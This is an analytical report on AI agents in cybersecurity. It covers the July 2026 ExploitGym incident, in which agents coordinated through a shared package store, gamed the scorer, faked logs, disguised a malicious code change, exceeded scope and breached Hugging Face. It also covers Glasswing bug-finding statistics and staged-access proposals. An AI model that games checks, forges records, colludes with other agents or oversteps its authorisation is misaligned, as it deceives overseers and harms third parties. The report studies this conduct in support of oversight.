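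ExploitGym is a test with 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In July 2026 OpenAI ran the test on tens of thousands of agents at once, without the filters its products use to block dangerous requests. Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal store, which ran on a product called Artifactory.

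METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI afterwards, along with an investigator from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in the software store. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

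OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July in its technical report. The agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems and login details they had found on the public internet. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one server to having administrator access to several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days later, after an alarm about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems.

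### Chasing the score

Many ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because the specified vulnerability provides no way to reach the flag. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in.

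Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their records for how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to deceive it, and broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so any of these agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the flag it had calculated, without breaking into Hugging Face.

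OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. METR used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, though METR didn't have time to check these labels closely.

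Both motives are forms of reward hacking, but the difference matters to defenders. Blocking access to the answers would stop an agent that is only trying to copy them. An agent that studies the scorer is trying to defeat the check, and defenders depend on checks to catch bad patches.

OpenAI found that its training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly, which training also rewarded. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

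A defensive agent could easily get an impossible task too. Someone might tell it to fix a flaw without changing the file that contains it, or to make a patch pass a test that is itself wrong. Training that rewards only finished tasks encourages the agent to look for a workaround. It would be safer to also reward the agent for reporting that it can't do the task as written.

### Leaving the authorised scope

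A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the break-in told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune concluded that the models didn't know they were hacking. METR's investigators later read the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. These support the employee's account but not Fortune's conclusion.

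The instructions limited the agents to the specified vulnerability. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task. This seems to have been a knowing breach of scope without hostility towards the victim.

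A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen login details. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it thought this would manipulate the owner into giving access. The models could evidently recognise ethical limits, but doing so rarely changed their behaviour.

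The agents also influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. In one case METR describes, an agent hesitated to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, until another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

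This makes one agent's behaviour a poor guide to the behaviour of many. If 1,200 agents each independently had a 0.1% chance of attacking an outside system, about one of them would do it. But if the first one could recruit the others, hundreds could attack. Companies that run many security agents should therefore treat messages between agents as untrusted. For example, OpenAI's Defense Factory lets agents add to a shared description of the company's systems, and an agent could use that description to pass bad instructions to the next.

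None of the agents told a person what was happening. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of these agents decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A company could easily fix part of this by giving every agent a way to contact a person and telling it that reporting a breach is part of the job. That might not have been enough in July, since the agents already disregarded clear instructions about scope.

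### Faking the record

The agents developed a way to run one command while the log showed another. At least 96 of the transcripts (about 7%) contain commands faked this way. METR saw only small, obvious trials of the method, and says it might have missed more skilful fakes.

The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. This is mildly reassuring, although a false log misleads anyone who reads it, whatever its purpose. In at least one case, an agent also wrote something misleading that a person was likely to see. It proposed a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as temporary network diagnostics, but nobody merged it.

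An agent that patches software could mislead a maintainer in the same way, by describing a harmful change as harmless. The maintainer therefore has to read the change as well as the description. The faked commands also show why a system that the agent cannot tamper with should keep the log.

METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered, agreed on its seven questions with METR, and could remove confidential material from the published text. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had restricted, and it didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, the questions METR wants investigations of such incidents to answer include that one and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.

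### Mistakes by people

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs before the attack and failed to act on others.

The first messages date from May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the software store asking other agents to upload it. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the store to communicate. They advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

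On 4 July the agents sent the store so much traffic that it failed. Investigators then found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI says the incident responders hadn't understood that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

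OpenAI had also given many agents the same login details for the store and set them tasks that nobody could complete. These errors don't excuse the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had ways to prevent the attack besides better alignment. It could have kept the tests off until it understood what the agents had been doing. Ending the June test alone would not have been enough, because the attack came from new runs in July that got out through a different flaw.

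In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. These breaches are harder to interpret. If people accidentally connect a test to real systems and tell a model to attack what it finds, the model may break in while following its instructions. Such a break-in is good evidence that the company needs to check its tests more carefully, but weaker evidence about alignment, unless the model noticed that the target was real and carried on.

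### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI's results suggest that agents take unsanctioned actions even when far fewer of them are running. AISI counted 19 such actions in 122 test runs, all of them in 10 of the runs. This clustering could mean that an agent that has taken one unsanctioned action is more likely to take another, or that a few runs contained more temptations. Either way, it seems sensible to stop a run at the first unsanctioned action rather than block only that action.

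AISI later tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a complete simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web.

The newer model's score is more than four times as high, but it may not be four times as willing to break the rules, because the score also depends on whether a model is able to complete an attack. If both models attempted one in 40% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about three-quarters of its attempts while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in about a sixth, the results would look much like these. The combined figure is still the important one for a company deciding whether to trust the model, because a model that becomes more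 skilled without becoming better at keeping to its scope is more dangerous.

OpenAI had a similar problem with the next version. Reuters reported that in September the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a model's failure to stay within scope can now delay its release, and that OpenAI's work after July hadn't solved the problem by September.

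### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and reduced its research systems' internet connections. It now requires high-risk model code to run inside virtual machines (simulated computers separate from the real one), with two independent layers of network controls. It also locked away the research model and stopped training models derived from it.

OpenAI now uses automated monitors to review the reasoning and actions of its most capable models during training and testing, and plans to extend them to every model that can use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

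That claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for. In June, staff let the test continue even though the alarm worked, so the rule about pausing may prove more useful than the monitor.

OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. Separate models now look for misaligned behaviour during training and discourage it. OpenAI is setting thresholds at which it will step in during a training run, and it wants its models to resist bad instructions from other agents.

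OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the clearest product of this work, to selected customers in November 2026. It is a version of GPT-6 Astra with extra training in finding, testing and fixing vulnerabilities. Its training included a simulation of the July incident, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of CyberScoop's reporting.

OpenAI measured the result with a honeypot, a decoy that tempts the model to attack a service outside its scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber left the decoy alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in all tests with them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, did so in 94.49% of tests without instructions. The failure rate without instructions thus fell from 5.51% to 0.07%,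 a factor of nearly 80. The lower rate implies at least 1,300 or so tests, since one failure in fewer tests would give a higher rate.

This is a big improvement, but it comes from OpenAI's own test. If the decoy resembles the simulation used in the model's training, the score may partly reflect practice on the same kind of trap. OpenAI seems aware of this problem, since it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the underlying model, to clarify how the honeypot test relates to training and to the Hugging Face incident. The revised card also warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

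Dragos, an industrial security company, tested OpenAI's cyber models on a mock power plant. Given almost no information, a model found two zero-days in software that manages the plant's protective equipment. OpenAI then refined its safeguards. The test used increasingly dangerous requests, so it is mainly evidence about the models' skill and whether safeguards stop a harmful user. It doesn't measure how often a model goes beyond its assigned task without being asked.

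OpenAI supplements GPT-6 Cyber's training with other safeguards. It monitors for actions that the customer hasn't authorised, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request is risky. OpenAI also recommends that customers use a sandbox, review the model's actions and keep people involved in high-risk work. These measures matter because the model is harder to contain than its predecessors. In authorised tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models broke out of isolated virtual environments and ran code on the host computers.

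### How far the tests carry over to defence

Using an AI to review a company's code differs from the July test. The company doesn't usually tell the AI to break into anything, it runs far fewer agents, and it can keep the safeguards on. OpenAI also restricts its most permissive cyber models to approved defenders (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

The safeguards may make a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, and the models' tendency to compromise systems outside their scope fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated these experiments, and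 an agent that has learned to study scorers might also learn to study reviewers. Still, given these results, an ordinary customer's agent is unlikely to behave like the ones in July.

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, the filters on commercial models couldn't distinguish its staff from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so the stolen login details in the logs never left the company. It used the model to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. This was the kind of narrow defensive job people propose for early AI, and the model seems to have done it well enough to be useful.

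METR's investigation also used AI under supervision. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, even though it was one of the two models that had joined the attack. They don't report that it went beyond its task, but it made mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent's description of the disguised change to Hugging Face's code didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive.

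METR saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A loyal AI that sorts security alerts could also miss a lie, by accepting an intruder's innocent explanation. In this kind of work, poor judgement was a more visible problem than disloyalty in 2026.

However, some of the conditions behind the July attack are common in defence. Security agents may work for days, share tools with other agents, get tasks they can't complete and find passwords that give them further access. The closer a defensive job comes to these conditions, the more relevant the July evidence is. It applies much more to a group of agents searching a company's live network than to one agent drafting patches in a sandbox.

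### Planting or hiding a flaw on purpose

None of these incidents involved a deployed security model deliberately planting a flaw in the code it was protecting or keeping quiet about one it had found. The nearest cases come from the July test, in which agents proposed the disguised change at Hugging Face and replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's software store with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran that version. The agents replaced the program to pass their task, but their motive would not have reduced the danger to anyone who installed it.

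The closest case outside testing involved two OpenAI agents that weakened the company's internal monitoring, but no public evidence shows that either had a hidden aim.

No deployed model has been confirmed to have planted a flaw in code, which is some evidence that deployed models don't often plant crude ones. A planted flaw stays in the code, where maintainers and other companies' models can find it, and the project's history shows who added it. If crude planted flaws were common, someone would probably have caught one by now. A rare and careful one could easily remain hidden, as the xz backdoor might have if it hadn't made remote logins slightly slower.

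A list of known incidents is weak evidence about whether models hide flaws they find. If a model deliberately leaves out a flaw and someone else finds it later, people will normally assume the model missed it, so the case would never be listed. OpenAI needed weeks to understand what the agents were doing in July, even though their activity was conspicuous, with thousands of messages and an outage that took down the software store.

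## What has AI bug-finding achieved at scale, and where does human review fall behind?

Companies and researchers published an average of about 3,800 software vulnerabilities a month between January 2024 and March 2026, and about 10,500 a month from April to October 2026, according to public records collected in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). AI probably explains a large part of the increase, since much stronger bug-finding models came out in spring 2026. But the records include only flaws that somebody reported. Anthropic alone has a list of tens of thousands of suspected flaws that nobody outside the company has checked.

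### Project Glasswing's own numbers

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let partners use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and tracks what happens to the findings on a public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, and the shares are calculated from them.

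| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside security firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidates (Claude's raw crashes and suspected flaws), judge how serious they are and write the reports, but they are far behind. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 candidates and manually reviewed only about 6,000 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Less than four weeks later, it had almost 9,000 more candidates but only about 400 more reviews. The firms have averaged roughly 200 reviews a week since April, so they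 would need almost three years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if Claude found nothing new.

The 94.2% includes flaws that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers probably won't fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic counts these because it learns what the maintainers think only after they read the report. The programme gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, so the rate may not hold for the 83% of candidates that no firm has reviewed.

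Anthropic now sends most reports (3,225 of 5,087, or 63%) straight to maintainers without review by the outside firms, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for all findings. Many findings that the firms have confirmed are still waiting to be reported because Anthropic and the firms lack the capacity.

In June, 6% of reported flaws had a patch, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In early September the share was about 18%, with the dashboard showing 421 patches for the roughly 2,300 reports Anthropic had sent by then. By November it had fallen to 12%, because the number of reports had more than doubled while the number of patches had risen by half. Over half of the reports were therefore at most about two months old, and maintainers usually get about 90 days to fix a flaw, so it is too early to say that they are ignoring the reports.

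### Why critics count only 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has followed the project since its launch. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes, about a third of Anthropic's figure.

Garrity counted entries in Anthropic's ledger, the dated list of hashed findings, instead of using the dashboard's total. Of the 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates, 419 were withdrawn, 193 had not yet gone to maintainers, 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked fixed, and 217 were marked fixed. The last two groups add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. So the ledger and the dashboard seem to cover the same reports, but about 400 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched are marked only as disclosed in the ledger.

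The most likely explanation is a delay, as Anthropic may mark a finding as fixed only when the period for private repair ends and it reveals the details. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, but the same gap existed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. His records also suggest that 217 is too low. He has attributed 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and companies usually publish a vulnerability together with its fix. The figure of 629 is therefore more believable, although outsiders can't check the fixes that Anthropic hasn't revealed.

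The same delay would explain why VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes between September and November. The dashboard's total rose by 208.

The fix rate also depends on the denominator. Garrity compares the fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.57% (Poireault's article has "less than 0.5%"). Even 629 fixes would be only 1.7%. But maintainers can't patch a flaw that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had told them about 13% of the candidates, so the low percentage is mainly evidence of slow review. Poireault also gives the 4,866 unfixed reports as "almost 13%" of the 5,276 valid ledger entries, but they are 92% of those entries and 13% of all candidates.

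Some of Garrity's other criticisms are stronger. In September he found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so some of the reviewers' scarce time went to problems that no longer existed.

His argument is weaker when he takes the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. Duplicates are still bad for maintainers. In early October Anthropic said it had sent them nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. In November, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the figure was 3,225. Perhaps a third of the unreviewed reports described bugs that Anthropic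 had already counted elsewhere.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier had earlier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The ledger now gives some of those details. Anthropic did not respond to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment on Garrity's November analysis, but it concedes on the dashboard that the true-positive rate is "only" one proxy for impact and that the number of patches is more reliable, though slow to show progress.

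### What curl's maintainers found

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service, in October 2026 to address the backlog. Maintainers who sign up get regular scans by the company's strongest models and receive the reports without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a trial of an early version, in which professional testers checked 97 findings rated high or critical. They judged 85 good enough to disclose, 11 real but already known or repeated, and one invalid.

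Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, joined at the end of October. On 5 November its maintainers received 45 reported vulnerabilities in one email. Claude had rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance.
- Three were not bugs at all.
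- One had the problem backwards. Following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Daniel Stenberg, who wrote this account, is one of curl's maintainers. VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine used an earlier count of 34 reports, so their figures for curl are out of date.

By these verdicts, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, close to the dashboard's 94.2%, but only five (11%) described a vulnerability. The dashboard's count and its critics' count can therefore both be correct, even though they support opposite conclusions about how good the findings are. A firm that asks only whether a bug is real will accept most of what Claude finds, but a maintainer also asks whether anyone could use the bug to do harm.

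Curl is a hard test, though. Its maintainers recently raised their bar for calling something a vulnerability, and Claude itself rated nearly all of these findings low severity, while the trial's findings were high or critical. Anton Arapov, a maintainer at OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a better experience. He told Anthropic that its reports were as good as people's and sometimes better, and that a report with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", since the engineer can verify it immediately.

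The reports still made a lot of work for curl's maintainers. Stenberg found them far too long. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read the report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email, 11 of the bugs were still open, and nobody had looked at another 23 that Anthropic had reported as ordinary bugs. Most were problems no user had ever run into. Stenberg is glad to have bugs reported but says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

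### What the partner companies achieved

The dashboard leaves out what Glasswing's partners found in their own products. Mosk tried to measure this by comparing 13 firms that had the model with 267 Chinese firms that couldn't get it. The 13 were the launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, plus IBM, which joined in May. He counted the vulnerabilities published in each firm's products every month from October 2025 to September 2026. If the Glasswing firms' counts grew faster than the Chinese firms' after the launch, he attributed the difference to the model.

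This comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no clear sign that their growth rates had differed before the partners got access. When he repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 extra vulnerabilities per firm each month from a baseline of 29. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose more, to two and a half times their earlier level. The model also seems to have found more than simple crashes. Disclosures of flaws that require understanding what a program is meant to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those of flaws that an automatic test can confirm.

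After the launch, the number of published flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32. The typical time between reserving a flaw's reference number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Both changes suggest that the firms were finding new flaws rather than publishing a backlog of old ones.

However, the increase was only about 40%, and less certain, when measured against 26 large non-Chinese firms. Mosk had to end that comparison in May, before Anthropic gave the model to about 150 more organisations, some of which may have been in the comparison group. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also small in April and May and grew later, so the shorter period probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates. Some of the 120% may still reflect other differences between American technology giants and Chinese router makers.

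VulnCheck calculates that the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic are about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and treats this as evidence of failure. But Mosk's main estimate is that the partners published roughly 2,800 extra vulnerabilities in the first six months. VulnCheck's count would miss most of these if the partners didn't mention Anthropic when they published them.

### Repair speed and attacks

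Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed down. He used the records of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. The Glasswing firms fixed those flaws at least about as fast as before, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Security teams at Linux distributions, which had no access to the model, still typically shipped a fix within a day of the flaw's publication.

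This evidence covers only flaws that somebody fixed or published, so it misses those still waiting in a queue. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms. If those firms had to publish all 10,000 at that pace, they would need about 21 months. The queue may still be growing even though the completed repairs were quick.

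Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. Afterwards, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms. Mosk thinks it fell because more vulnerabilities were published, not because attackers exploited fewer of them, since the number exploited stayed at about 6.5 a month.

So the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped attackers, but there is also no evidence yet that the model has deprived them of usable flaws. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change, because few flaws are exploited. Many attacks in the period also used flaws that the attackers had found before April, so if defenders are now finding flaws first, the benefit would show up later.

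### Who was left out

Anthropic has barred companies controlled from China or Russia from using any of its models since before it released Mythos Preview. This voluntary policy divided software makers much as an export control would. Mosk's 120% measures how much faster firms with the model disclosed flaws than Chinese firms without it, so it is also an estimate of the gap the policy opened.

The Chinese firms did have AI, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored only 21.4 in a US government test of exploit-writing, where Mythos Preview scored 57.2. Z.ai's next model came much closer to Mythos Preview at attacking Chrome, so the gap in tools may not last. A gap in software security could last longer, because Chinese firms would still have to find and fix the flaws their rivals have already removed.

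The restriction can also hurt people in countries that have access. The Chinese products attackers exploit most are routers and cameras, which they infect and link into large networks that can attack a company anywhere. Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so Anthropic has a good reason not to give a tool for writing exploits to firms that may have to share their findings with a rival government. But it could still send those firms finished reports about their own products, as it does for open-source projects.

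Independent researchers were also left out. Many earn money by reporting flaws to large companies, and they were now competing with those companies' own AI. Researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code found 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Part of the drop may have begun before the launch, but the researchers don't seem to have left the field. If they shifted their effort to companies without the model, the restricted release had a useful side effect.

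### After the patch

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then attack systems whose owners haven't installed it. These n-day attacks used to take considerable skill and time, which gave users a grace period. Tools like exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on an attacker's server, can now carry them out without human help.

Roughly:

days exposed = days until the user installs the patch − days until an attacker has an exploit

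If a company takes 90 days to update and an attacker needs 30 days to write an exploit, the company is exposed for 60 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, the company is exposed for 89 days. According to an October report in Infosecurity Magazine, the credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

Attackers had exploited 221 (2.4%) of the 9,246 vulnerabilities disclosed in Glasswing firms' products between January 2024 and March 2026, as of late October 2026. More than half of the 221 were already under attack when they became public. For the other 95 or so, the first evidence of an attack came after publication, so users who updated promptly might have been safe.

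Mosk also found that the number of Glasswing vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two-thirds after the launch, roughly in line with disclosures, while the number that attackers used stayed flat. He suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. But a tool like exploit_agent adds capacity, and attackers with enough of it could start using the flaws they now pass over. The extra disclosures would then be more dangerous than they were in 2026, unless users also install patches faster.

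### What people give up when they can't keep up

Each new model also adds to the findings that people must review. Help Net Security reported in November that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed. When findings arrive faster than people can check them, people are tempted to check less. How much more aligned the AI must then be depends on which checks they drop.

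Anthropic has already dropped outside review for most of its bug reports. This seems acceptable when a report includes a working proof of vulnerability that the maintainer can run. False reports take up maintainers' time, as they did at curl, but they are unlikely to lead to changes in the software.

Reviewers rely more on the AI's honesty when it helps decide what they review. They can handle about one candidate in six, and the programme puts serious flaws first. If Claude's own rating determines which flaws look serious, a flaw it rates low may wait for years. In practice its ratings have been too high, which is the safer mistake, and nothing suggests it has buried a flaw on purpose. But a misaligned model could keep a flaw unfixed by describing it accurately but rating it minor. If the firms had spent 5% of their reviews on a random sample of the candidates they otherwise skipped, they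 would have checked about 1% of those candidates. That would be enough to show whether the low ratings are usually right, but it would probably miss a single flaw the model had rated low on purpose.

Letting the AI apply its own patches is the most dangerous shortcut. One of the 45 curl reports recommended a change that would have opened a security hole. This was presumably an honest mistake, and a maintainer caught it. A system that installed patches automatically would have needed another way to catch it, and the report's explanation would have supported the wrong change. Human approval doesn't solve this completely, since maintainers in Patch the Planet had already merged the changes in which Trail of Bits later found 21 regressions. A model could have hidden a deliberate weakening of a security protection among that many ordinary regressions.

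Curl has relaxed a different safeguard and now handles minor vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more people can help assess and fix them. Stenberg posted all 45 reports as public issues, some before anyone had written a fix, so attackers can read them too. Public handling seems sensible for such minor flaws, and it requires nothing more of the AI, since outsiders can check its claims. It would be a mistake for serious flaws, so the maintainers still have to sort the reports correctly before publishing them.

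### Paying for more review

The alternative is to pay enough people to keep up. Assuming that an engineer takes one day to check a candidate and that the day costs $1,000, both guesses, checking the remaining 31,590 would cost about $32 million and require around 140 engineers working for a year. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company's Defender Advantage Fund offers $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, and the company had earlier donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. Credits are useful to a project that wants to search its code or draft patches. They are much less useful to one that already has more reports than it can read, which would benefit more from cash.

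Governments can pay for review too. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to coordinate scanning, validate findings and decide which flaws to fix first. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security titled her essay on it *All that Glitters is Not Patched*. A clearinghouse could at least spare maintainers the repeated reports, because it would see what several AI companies had found in the same code.

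More reviewers wouldn't remove every bottleneck. An outside engineer can confirm that a bug is real, but curl's maintainers disagreed with Claude mostly about whether the bugs mattered. Judging that takes people who know the project, and those people usually also have to write or approve the fix. So some of the money should go to maintainers, to give them time to read reports and write tests. A good test also checks every later patch, whether a person or an AI wrote the patch.

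AI companies could also send fewer reports. If Anthropic had sent curl only the finding that Claude rated medium, the maintainers would have saved days of work but missed four low-severity vulnerabilities and a few dozen bugs that no user had noticed. Many projects would accept that trade-off. OSS Scanner already lets maintainers explain what to test, which inputs could be hostile and how to rate severity, and lets them pause reports when they fall behind. But a severity cut-off would again rely on Claude's ratings.

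AI gets faster every few months, so no budget will let humans read everything that future models produce. But software can rerun proofs and many of the tests, leaving people to judge what a program should do, how serious a flaw is and whether a patch belongs in a release. If money is short, it makes more sense to delay reading reports of suspected minor flaws than to stop reading patches, because a bad patch can make the software worse for everyone who installs it, while an unread report leaves it unchanged.

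## What evidence would justify giving an AI more access?

When findings pile up faster than people can check them, organisations will want the AI to decide more by itself. Brockman suggests gradually widening an AI's role in sorting security alerts "as confidence grows". He doesn't say what should produce that confidence, or when a company should withdraw a permission.

### Widening access in steps

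The first column lists Brockman's four steps. The other columns give one way a company could decide when to move to the next step and when to go back.

| Step | Measure before the next step | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Scan one repository and review old alerts, without changing anything | Share of its reported flaws that people can reproduce, and share of past break-ins it recognises | It tries to reach systems outside the task |
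| Comment on proposed code changes | Share of planted flaws it catches | Engineers start approving whatever it passes |
| Sort live alerts | Agreement with a person who judges a random sample of the same alerts | It dismisses a staged break-in or obeys text in a log |
| Close narrowly defined false alarms | Errors in a random sample of closed alerts | It closes a real attack |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for the first step. Suppose a company gives the AI 500 old alerts, 20 of which were real break-ins. An AI that called every alert false would be right 96% of the time, so the company needs to know how many of the 20 the AI catches. Even a perfect score is weak evidence, because an AI that misses one break-in in ten on average would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time. The company should therefore stage more break-ins to test the AI before relying on it.

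In live triage, the person checking the sample shouldn't see the AI's verdict first, because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. In the last step, ordinary software should decide whether an alert fits the definition of a false alarm. If the AI decided this itself, it could gradually widen its own permissions.

An AI doesn't have to lose its access over an honest mistake that is rare and does little damage. It should lose access if it deliberately exceeds its scope or gives a false account of its work, even if no harm results. The AI commentator thezvi argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that an attempt should count as an incident even if something prevents it or the model strategically abandons it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the barrier.

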